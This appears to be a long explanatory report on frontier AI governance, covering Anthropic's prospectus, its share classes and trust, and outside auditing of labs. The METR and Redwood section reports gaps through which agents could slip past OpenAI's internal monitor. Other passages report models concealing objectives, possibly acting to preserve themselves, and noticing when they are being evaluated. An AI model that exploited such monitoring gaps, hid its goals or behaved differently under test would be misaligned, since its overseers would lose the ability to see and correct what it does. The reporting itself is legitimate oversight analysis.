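Critics have long suspected large AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve themselves instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Regulation usually favors large companies by imposing a fixed cost. Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. The large company might welcome the law if it kept the small one out of the market.

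Exemptions for smaller companies weaken the explanation that AI companies support regulation mainly to drive out start-ups, because a company with that aim would not ask legislators to spare them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Altman made a similar request in 2023.

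A coordinated slowdown could also benefit large labs by preserving their current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about commercial incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because customers lose while the companies save money. An exemption for safety would therefore need outside supervision, or companies could use it to protect their profits.

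The other reading is that companies in a race can sincerely want rules that bind everyone, including themselves. The worked example shows that this is possible, and Anthropic's positions on pre-emption and liability fit this reading better than they fit capture. Its amendments to SB 1047 fit either. OpenAI's lobbying fits neither very well, because a company seeking capture would ask for rules that hurt its rivals, while OpenAI mostly asked states for fewer rules. Reluctance to accept new obligations explains its lobbying better, although its safety cases and its September pause would be evidence against that explanation if outsiders confirm them.

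Better evidence would be whether a company keeps asking for the same limit after its position in the race changes. A company that fears the race should still want the limit after falling behind, when it no longer has a lead to protect. Anthropic has not yet faced this test since it called for a slowdown. OpenAI partly has, because it endorsed slower development after Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, but a company that is behind may also hope that a slowdown will hold the leader back.

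If Congress takes up a pacing bill, each company's private suggestions to legislators will be a more direct test of whether it wants stronger inspection of its own training runs or exceptions for the methods it relies on most. Legislators could publish those suggestions alongside the bill.

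## Anthropic's prospectus: what a company says when it is legally liable

A company risks much more by exaggerating in a prospectus than in an essay or a letter to legislators, because investors who lose money can sue over what the prospectus told them and what it left out. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, in the Form S-1 it filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's is still confidential, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two companies' wording.

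### Why a prospectus differs from a blog post

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the filing misstated an important fact or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable, unless they show they checked the facts with reasonable care.

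After a company lists its shares, investors can also sue over a misleading blog post, but they have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A reader who owns no shares has no claim under these laws.

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If the prospectus had hidden a serious problem and the shares fell to $60 when the problem became public, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total. An extra paragraph of warning costs almost nothing by comparison, so a company's lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. These warnings are called risk factors.

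The same rule encourages vague warnings. If a company writes that something "could" harm its business, the sentence is hard to prove false. Warning investors about a danger also does not oblige the company to reduce it. Courts have been less forgiving when a company described something that had already happened as a mere possibility. The most informative risk factors are therefore those that report present facts.

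The cover of the filing states, as is standard, that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, so any check comes later, when investors who have lost money sue. Statements of values are even harder to enforce. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out.

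### What Anthropic warned investors about

Risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Axios counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 for Meta. A long list can bury its most important items, so length is a poor measure of openness. But several of Anthropic's warnings would look strange in any other company's filing.

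The best-known passage in the prospectus concerns catastrophe, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. It adds that such systems might act harmfully on their own and at scale, whether because their goals differ from people's or because they try to preserve themselves.

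In other passages, Anthropic makes more definite admissions about its main product, which it could not make lightly. It states that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It calls its safeguards "incomplete" and says that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

Anthropic also warns that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Nolan reports that Anthropic admits its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are as a result.

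A model used to check other models may miss the same flaws they do. Suppose a test normally catches 90 of every 100 flaws. If the model that helped write the test can't detect 30 of them, the test will catch 90 percent of the other 70, or only 63, but it will still seem to the company to work. Anthropic has a commercial reason to take this risk, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research.

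Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share offering. If it had only that money to pay for the $1 trillion harm in the earlier example of a two-month delay, it could cover about 12 percent, and without enough insurance the victims would bear much of the rest.

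The filing is less specific about putting safety ahead of returns. On the cover, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance competing interests as Delaware law requires, a statement any public benefit corporation could make. It does not say how much profit the directors would give up for safety, or in what circumstances.

Anthropic had reasons both to be clear about whether it would sacrifice profits and to be vague. A company that expects to do so is legally safer if it warns investors first, but a blunt warning might lower the price of the shares it is about to sell. If Anthropic's share price had been 1 percent lower, the offering would have raised about $900 million less.

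### Whether the filing plays the danger down

Mowshowitz, who commented on the filing passage by passage, thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as routine. He also thought Anthropic played down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

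The wording on extinction supports him. "Concerns have been raised" is true of any danger anyone has worried about, and it leaves open how far the company's leaders share the concern. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. His September essay on pacing and Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon were just as blunt.

The wording is cautious for a legal reason. Nobody can dispute that people have raised concerns, but a figure of 10 to 25 percent is one man's opinion, and other directors who signed the filing may not share it. Liability also does least to encourage frankness about the worst outcome, human extinction, because it works by letting investors sue after a loss, and no investors would be left to sue.

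Mowshowitz's reading is less convincing for smaller dangers. Anthropic told investors that people had got past its safeguards and that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives. Its publicity is much gentler. Its president, Daniela Amodei, opens the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) with benefits, such as faster Ebola reports in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people had used Claude to find. She writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

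The filing therefore describes extinction risk in milder terms than Anthropic's senior staff use in public, though it describes everyday failures more bluntly than the foreword does. Someone who wants to know how the company sees its own risks needs to read both the filing and what its staff write under their own names.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with bold stands, some at substantial sacrifice, and with a safety culture that he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. He judges the filing by what he thinks the danger calls for, whereas a securities lawyer would judge it by whether an investor could later claim to have been misled. A short, well-hedged sentence may be enough to meet the lawyer's standard.

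### Who holds the votes

The prospectus is also the fullest public description of who controls Anthropic. The company has five classes of shares, and it sold only Class A to the public. The table combines the filing's cover page with two accounts of its terms, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

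| Class | Holders | General shareholder vote | Claim on profits | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | 49.9 percent in total | Yes | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent | No | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | No | Votes on certain limited matters |
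| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | None |

The founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote, which is used to elect the other three directors, so they decide who fills those seats whenever they agree. Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together, they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, but a founder could give away 98 percent and keep the same say over the Class F share.

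Founder control is common in the technology industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had before, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. A month later The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan.

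The arrangement prevents "amoral drift" through a takeover, since a bidder could buy every Class A share and still lose a general vote. But if most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so ordinary shareholders decide. The founders lose this power altogether if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

The trust is much more unusual. It has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, which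 supports his view, although trustees can hire or consult people who are.

Anthropic describes the trust's role differently in its public announcement and its filing. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic said the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The filing explicitly denies that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because the trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. But a reader of the announcement could easily think the trustees review each new model, which the filing rules out.

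### If directors block a profitable release

Suppose Anthropic has finished the model from the earlier example. The four directors elected by the trust want to hold it back for a year, at a cost of $13.6 billion in revenue. The other three want to release it.

The four directors must first bring the decision to the board, since Anthropic's safety framework normally leaves it to the chief executive and a safety officer. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such a decision. But a board supervises management and can dismiss the chief executive, so four determined directors could insist that the board decide.

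Angry investors would then look for a way to replace them:

1. **Public shareholders** vote only on the three other seats. Even there the founders can outvote them. The company warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.
2. **The founders** can replace those three directors, but all three already favour release. The vote would still be four to three.
3. **The trustees** can remove the four directors and elect others. Nobody else elects the trustees, because they choose their own colleagues and successors by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. With four trustees in office, investors would need to persuade three.
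4. **A court** could hear a shareholder's suit, but Delaware's protection for informed, disinterested directors makes success unlikely.

On paper, the four can hold out for as long as the trustees support them, but their majority depends on all four seats being full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explained that one seat was vacant in early October 2026. The trust's three directors were then equal in number to the other three, who were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The charter then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie, so he could have released the model if the disagreement had come that week.

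Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever can withhold that approval might be able to keep the seat empty and leave the trust's directors without a majority.

If Anthropic's directors approve a release that the trustees consider reckless, the trustees have no power of their own to stop it. They can replace directors, but that takes time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly. However, OpenAI's two boards share members, while Anthropic's trustees are a separate body.

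None of these rules would stop staff from leaving or suppliers from withdrawing support, which is how OpenAI's board lost in 2023. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that the contracts don't show that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

### Whether anyone can end or overrule the trust

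Fried and Reiter published a comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in May 2026, five months before the filing. They examine companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice.

Ben & Jerry's is their clearest case of guardians who harmed both the investors and their own mission. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission, and who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, and that seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave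 the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the territories where the directors had tried to stop sales.

Fried considered Anthropic's design better because a large enough majority of its investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, a power he and Reiter call a "kill switch". He expected the threat alone to be enough, since trustees who feared removal would back down before investors became too angry. The designers had intended the power as a safeguard for stockholders. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the majority required would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and a firm commitment mattered more.

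The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several share classes. In an October post, loops concluded that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the separate, unpublished trust agreement, and called on Anthropic to release it along with a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust could choose.

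Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders, together with the employees, overrule the trust, which is very different from giving investors that power. If a rule requires two thirds of the general vote, the Class A shares cannot reach it alone, because they have only 49.9 percent. The founders could reach it with the Class F share and about a third of the Class A votes. Investors could act without the founders only under a rule that excluded the Class F share.

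If the founders effectively hold the switch, Fried's argument implies that trustees would have reason to back down when the founders objected, rather than when investors did. The trust might then protect Anthropic's mission well against a hedge fund but poorly against the company's own chief executive. The employees' Class E votes would be the remaining obstacle, but employees may side with their chief executive, as OpenAI's did, and they have their own shares to protect.

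This would not comfort investors much either, because they could no longer remove guardians who were destroying the value of their shares. Fried and Reiter saw that danger in the case of Ben & Jerry's. Buyers at least had the chance to learn about the founders' power before they bought shares.

### The scholars' doubts and the company's defence

Frazier calls the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Because trustees now choose one another, the founders' early choices may continue to shape the trust long after those first trustees leave.

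Other scholars focus on the company's public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter to explain what such a purpose can achieve. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse such an offer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead American labs to loosen their own restrictions.

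The listed public benefit corporations offer little precedent for Anthropic. They include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the insurer Lemonade. All of them are much smaller than Anthropic, and their public benefits are easier to check. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it benefits humanity.

Anthropic argues that an ordinary board would be accountable only to people with money at stake. In its explanation of the trust, it says it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. It designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. This is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, but the directors the trustees elect are not necessarily insulated in the same way.

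The trust's designers fairly called it a modest experiment. Fried also notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not adopt anything like it. He thinks the need to win over trustees or their directors can slow a company in a fast-moving business. Slowing the company is partly the purpose of the trust, because Anthropic may need to slow down.

### Since the shares began trading

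Trading began on November 19. Investors paid nearly $120 billion, including for the extra shares that the banks chose to buy and a private sale held at the same time. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. That is well above the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September, so the company could not easily blame a shortage of cash if it rushed a release in the coming year.

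The private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $26 billion for non-voting shares. Five of the seven supply Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through partners, and Google's and AMD's purchases partly brought forward $12.5 billion of financing they had already promised. Broadcom now supplies Anthropic, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment and owns about $1 billion of its stock. A long pause in development could hurt Broadcom in all three roles.

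Executives' financial interests are easier to see now that Anthropic is listed, because insiders at listed companies must report their trades. On November 27 the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, exercised options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold the shares for about $75 million (Rao, 2026, *Form 4*). He sold roughly 5 percent of his shares and options. Such sales are common after a listing and are not evidence of bad conduct. His remaining holdings were worth about $1.3 billion at the sale price, so a safety decision that moved the share price by 10 percent would change their value by about $130 million.

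Three days later Dario Amodei announced the six-week training delay. In the worked example, a release delay of that length costs $1.6 billion in revenue, which is 1.4 percent of what the company had just raised and an amount it could easily afford. The announcement gave investors an early example of the sacrifices that the prospectus had described only in general terms.

The listing has not reassured everyone who shares the company's stated concerns. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on November 28 that Anthropic was losing allies in the AI safety movement that had helped create it. Those allies had often vouched for the company when outsiders could not see inside it.

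## Who checks the companies' claims, and who pays them

An independent audit is a check of a company's claims by an outside body that can see the evidence and has no stake in the result. Frontier labs began letting evaluators work inside their offices in 2026, but few of the evaluators' checks meet every part of that definition. The lab usually chooses its evaluators, decides what they may see and has some control over what they publish.

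### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company and flag signs of misbehaviour for staff to review. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from the testing group METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested this system on site. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

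The two researchers found several weaknesses that an agent could in principle have used to avoid the monitor. They also estimated its coverage, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI intended the monitor to cover roughly 75 to 94 percent of the traffic the researchers could measure from agents running on its strongest models. For agents in Codex, its coding tool, the figure was 99.2 percent, but one gap probably left about a tenth of that Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. When the exercise began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs.

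OpenAI's staff had already noticed the Codex gap, and they fixed it during the exercise. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that the company later told METR it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated this claim. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

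The review gave outsiders a lower estimate of the monitor's coverage than OpenAI had given. In March, according to Bot Mutiny, the company said that less than 0.1 percent of its coding-agent traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. METR estimated that the monitor covered only about 89 percent of Codex traffic between May and July, because it missed a tenth of the 99.2 percent it was supposed to cover. Both figures could have been reported honestly, since they describe different months and the share of traffic a company means to monitor can differ from the share it actually monitors. OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure the gap precisely, so it may not have known how large the gap was.

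METR could not tell whether any agent had exploited the weaknesses. It could not measure how many agents ran on a separate service OpenAI uses for research, and it did not test the expanded system OpenAI was building at the time. The exercise was also not designed to explain why the gaps had lasted. If a safety team had asked for more engineers and lost them to a product launch, a test of the monitor would not have revealed it.

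OpenAI also controlled what the public learned. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company, but the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted. METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief account, from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had no independent right to say what OpenAI had removed, but it stood by every finding it published.

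OpenAI had a good reason to keep some details of the weaknesses secret, since they could help an agent or an attacker. It could also have used the same terms to hide embarrassing numbers, though it did not hide the coverage figures. Readers can therefore trust the published findings, but they cannot assume that there were no problems beyond those reported.

### Evaluators who depend on being invited

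METR does not take payment from companies for its independent assessments. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators used this access to run experiments on the models, so it gave them little personal reason to please OpenAI.

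Their need for future access was a stronger pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redacting the report, but stood by their conclusions. The admission shows that a checker who takes no money can still have a conflict of interest. The investigators volunteered it and published it alongside their findings, which meets the standard of candour that applies to the labs.

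The terms of access matter, and they changed quickly at Anthropic. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found new weaknesses, though none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report (METR, 2026). In October METR reviewed a section of a later risk report, relying only on the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it.

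By November METR had seen extensive internal data and had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic's terms allowed it to disagree in public. An evaluator with no revenue at stake adds the most on questions like this, where Karnofsky had felt pressure to reach the convenient answer.

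### Five ways to check a lab

The forms of outside checking differ in who chooses the checker, who pays and what the checker can see.

| Form | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The lab | Varies; METR takes no fee | Usually a nearly finished model, from outside the company |
| Evaluators inside the lab | The lab | Varies; METR takes no fee | The systems, staff and documents that the lab opens to them |
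| Government institute | The government, though it may need the lab's cooperation | Taxpayers | Depends on the law or on an agreement with the lab |
| Public rating | The rating organisation | Mostly its donors | Public documents and, in some ratings, companies' answers to questions |
| Audit under Illinois law | The lab | The lab | Material reasonably needed to judge compliance |

Companies have most often invited outside testers to examine a model before its release. These tests can show what a model can do, but they come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models for signs of scheming and hopes to do more work inside labs, so it stands to gain from this argument. But the dates support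 it, because the attack took place during OpenAI's internal tests.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that someone might be evaluating it rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent.

Late testing also makes it more expensive for a lab to act on what testers find. The model in the earlier worked example brings in $3.4 billion a quarter, so each week of delay costs about $260 million in revenue. A tester who finds a problem a week before launch is asking the lab to give up that much, whereas fixing the same problem during training may take only some engineers' time.

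### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs host evaluators continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. They point to nuclear power, where the American regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant, and to banking, where another regulator keeps staff at the largest banks. Both regulators get most of their money from fees on the companies they inspect, but those companies cannot dismiss an inspector or choose a more lenient one. AI labs still decide whether each review takes place, so they can invite evaluators when they expect good results.

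Anthropic has gone furthest towards continuous access. On October 15, 2026, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November, the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September. For example, OpenAI agreed to let METR study only its largest reinforcement learning run in the first phase, though METR can set its own priorities within that run.

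Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are much better than those of METR's summer exercise.

Apollo could still be unable to report some evidence of commercial pressure, because it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager shortened a test to meet a launch date. If no document records the decision and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

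OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that a lab might buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that lab. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the rules for the pilots. A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, and in some industries at its competitors too.

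### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a lab's money or future business, but it may still need the lab's cooperation. Britain's AISI, for example, did not receive Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release.

A regulator with legal powers is in a stronger position to check the companies' claims. By October 2026 the European Union's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report cited by Bot Mutiny. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to using qualified independent evaluators. But a government that wants its national AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or that buys their models for its military, may not want to publish a finding that holds them back.

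### Ratings built from documents

Organisations can rate AI companies from public documents without being invited to do so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. The institute collects public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts uses them to grade each company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the index as covering 33 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company scored higher than a D on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses people.

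The index is broad, but its grades depend on how the experts judge very different kinds of evidence. A company that answers the questionnaire fully may also get a better grade than one that does the same work and says less about it.

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, examined a narrower subject in more detail, scoring the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check each judgement.

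Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, which suggests that unrealistic criteria are not the only reason for the low scores. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development.

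The study measured what companies had written down, so a high score does not mean that a company behaves well. A lab that promises four weeks of testing before each release and then skips it would score higher than a lab that always tests for four weeks but never mentions this in its framework. When the study appeared, for example, Anthropic's framework still contained its promise to stop, but the company later dropped most of that promise.

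Ratings can still improve conduct indirectly. A written promise gives employees, journalists and regulators something to hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment also makes it harder for another to call the same commitment impractical. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Outsiders can see such changes only if somebody keeps comparing the documents.

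### What the state laws require

Three American states have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties for large frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

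New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Neither law requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both require a large developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the developer writes this policy itself. A developer could comply by describing a very limited role for outsiders.

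Illinois went further with SB 315, enacted in July 2026. A large developer must state in its safety reports how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must examine the company's compliance and its internal controls, the procedures it uses to ensure compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety.

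The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois law treats an auditor as independent if its fee doesn't depend on the result and it has no other financial interest in the developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor the material it reasonably needs. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days, with copies for the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

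The audit will test whether a company keeps its promises, not whether they are good enough. If a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause when a test shows danger, it complies whether or not it pauses. A company can make its audit easier by promising less. The weaknesses Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks will limit what an honest auditor can conclude. The auditor could still catch a company that skipped a test it had clearly promised.

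### When a company pays its own auditor

In some other industries, companies have long paid the firms that check them. Moody's, one of the two main American credit-rating agencies, began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970. The other, Standard & Poor's, charged investors until 1974, when it also switched to charging the companies. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the years between the two changes to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

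When investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging bond issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was among bonds with weaker credit or likely to bring in higher fees, where an agency had more to gain from giving higher ratings. The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that a general improvement in the bonds explains the change.

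Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Their experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

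Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. It also concerned a physical quantity that a second team could measure again. An AI auditor will often have to judge whether a lab's argument for safety is reasonable. A second auditor could honestly disagree, so a lenient judgement is harder to expose in AI than in pollution control.

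SB 315 bans audit fees that depend on the result, but this removes only part of an auditor's financial incentive to please the lab. An auditor that charged $5 million a year and hoped to keep the client for another five years would have $25 million at stake, even though no single fee depended on what it found. If the law lets a lab replace an auditor after an unfavourable report, other auditors will see that such a report can lose them a client.

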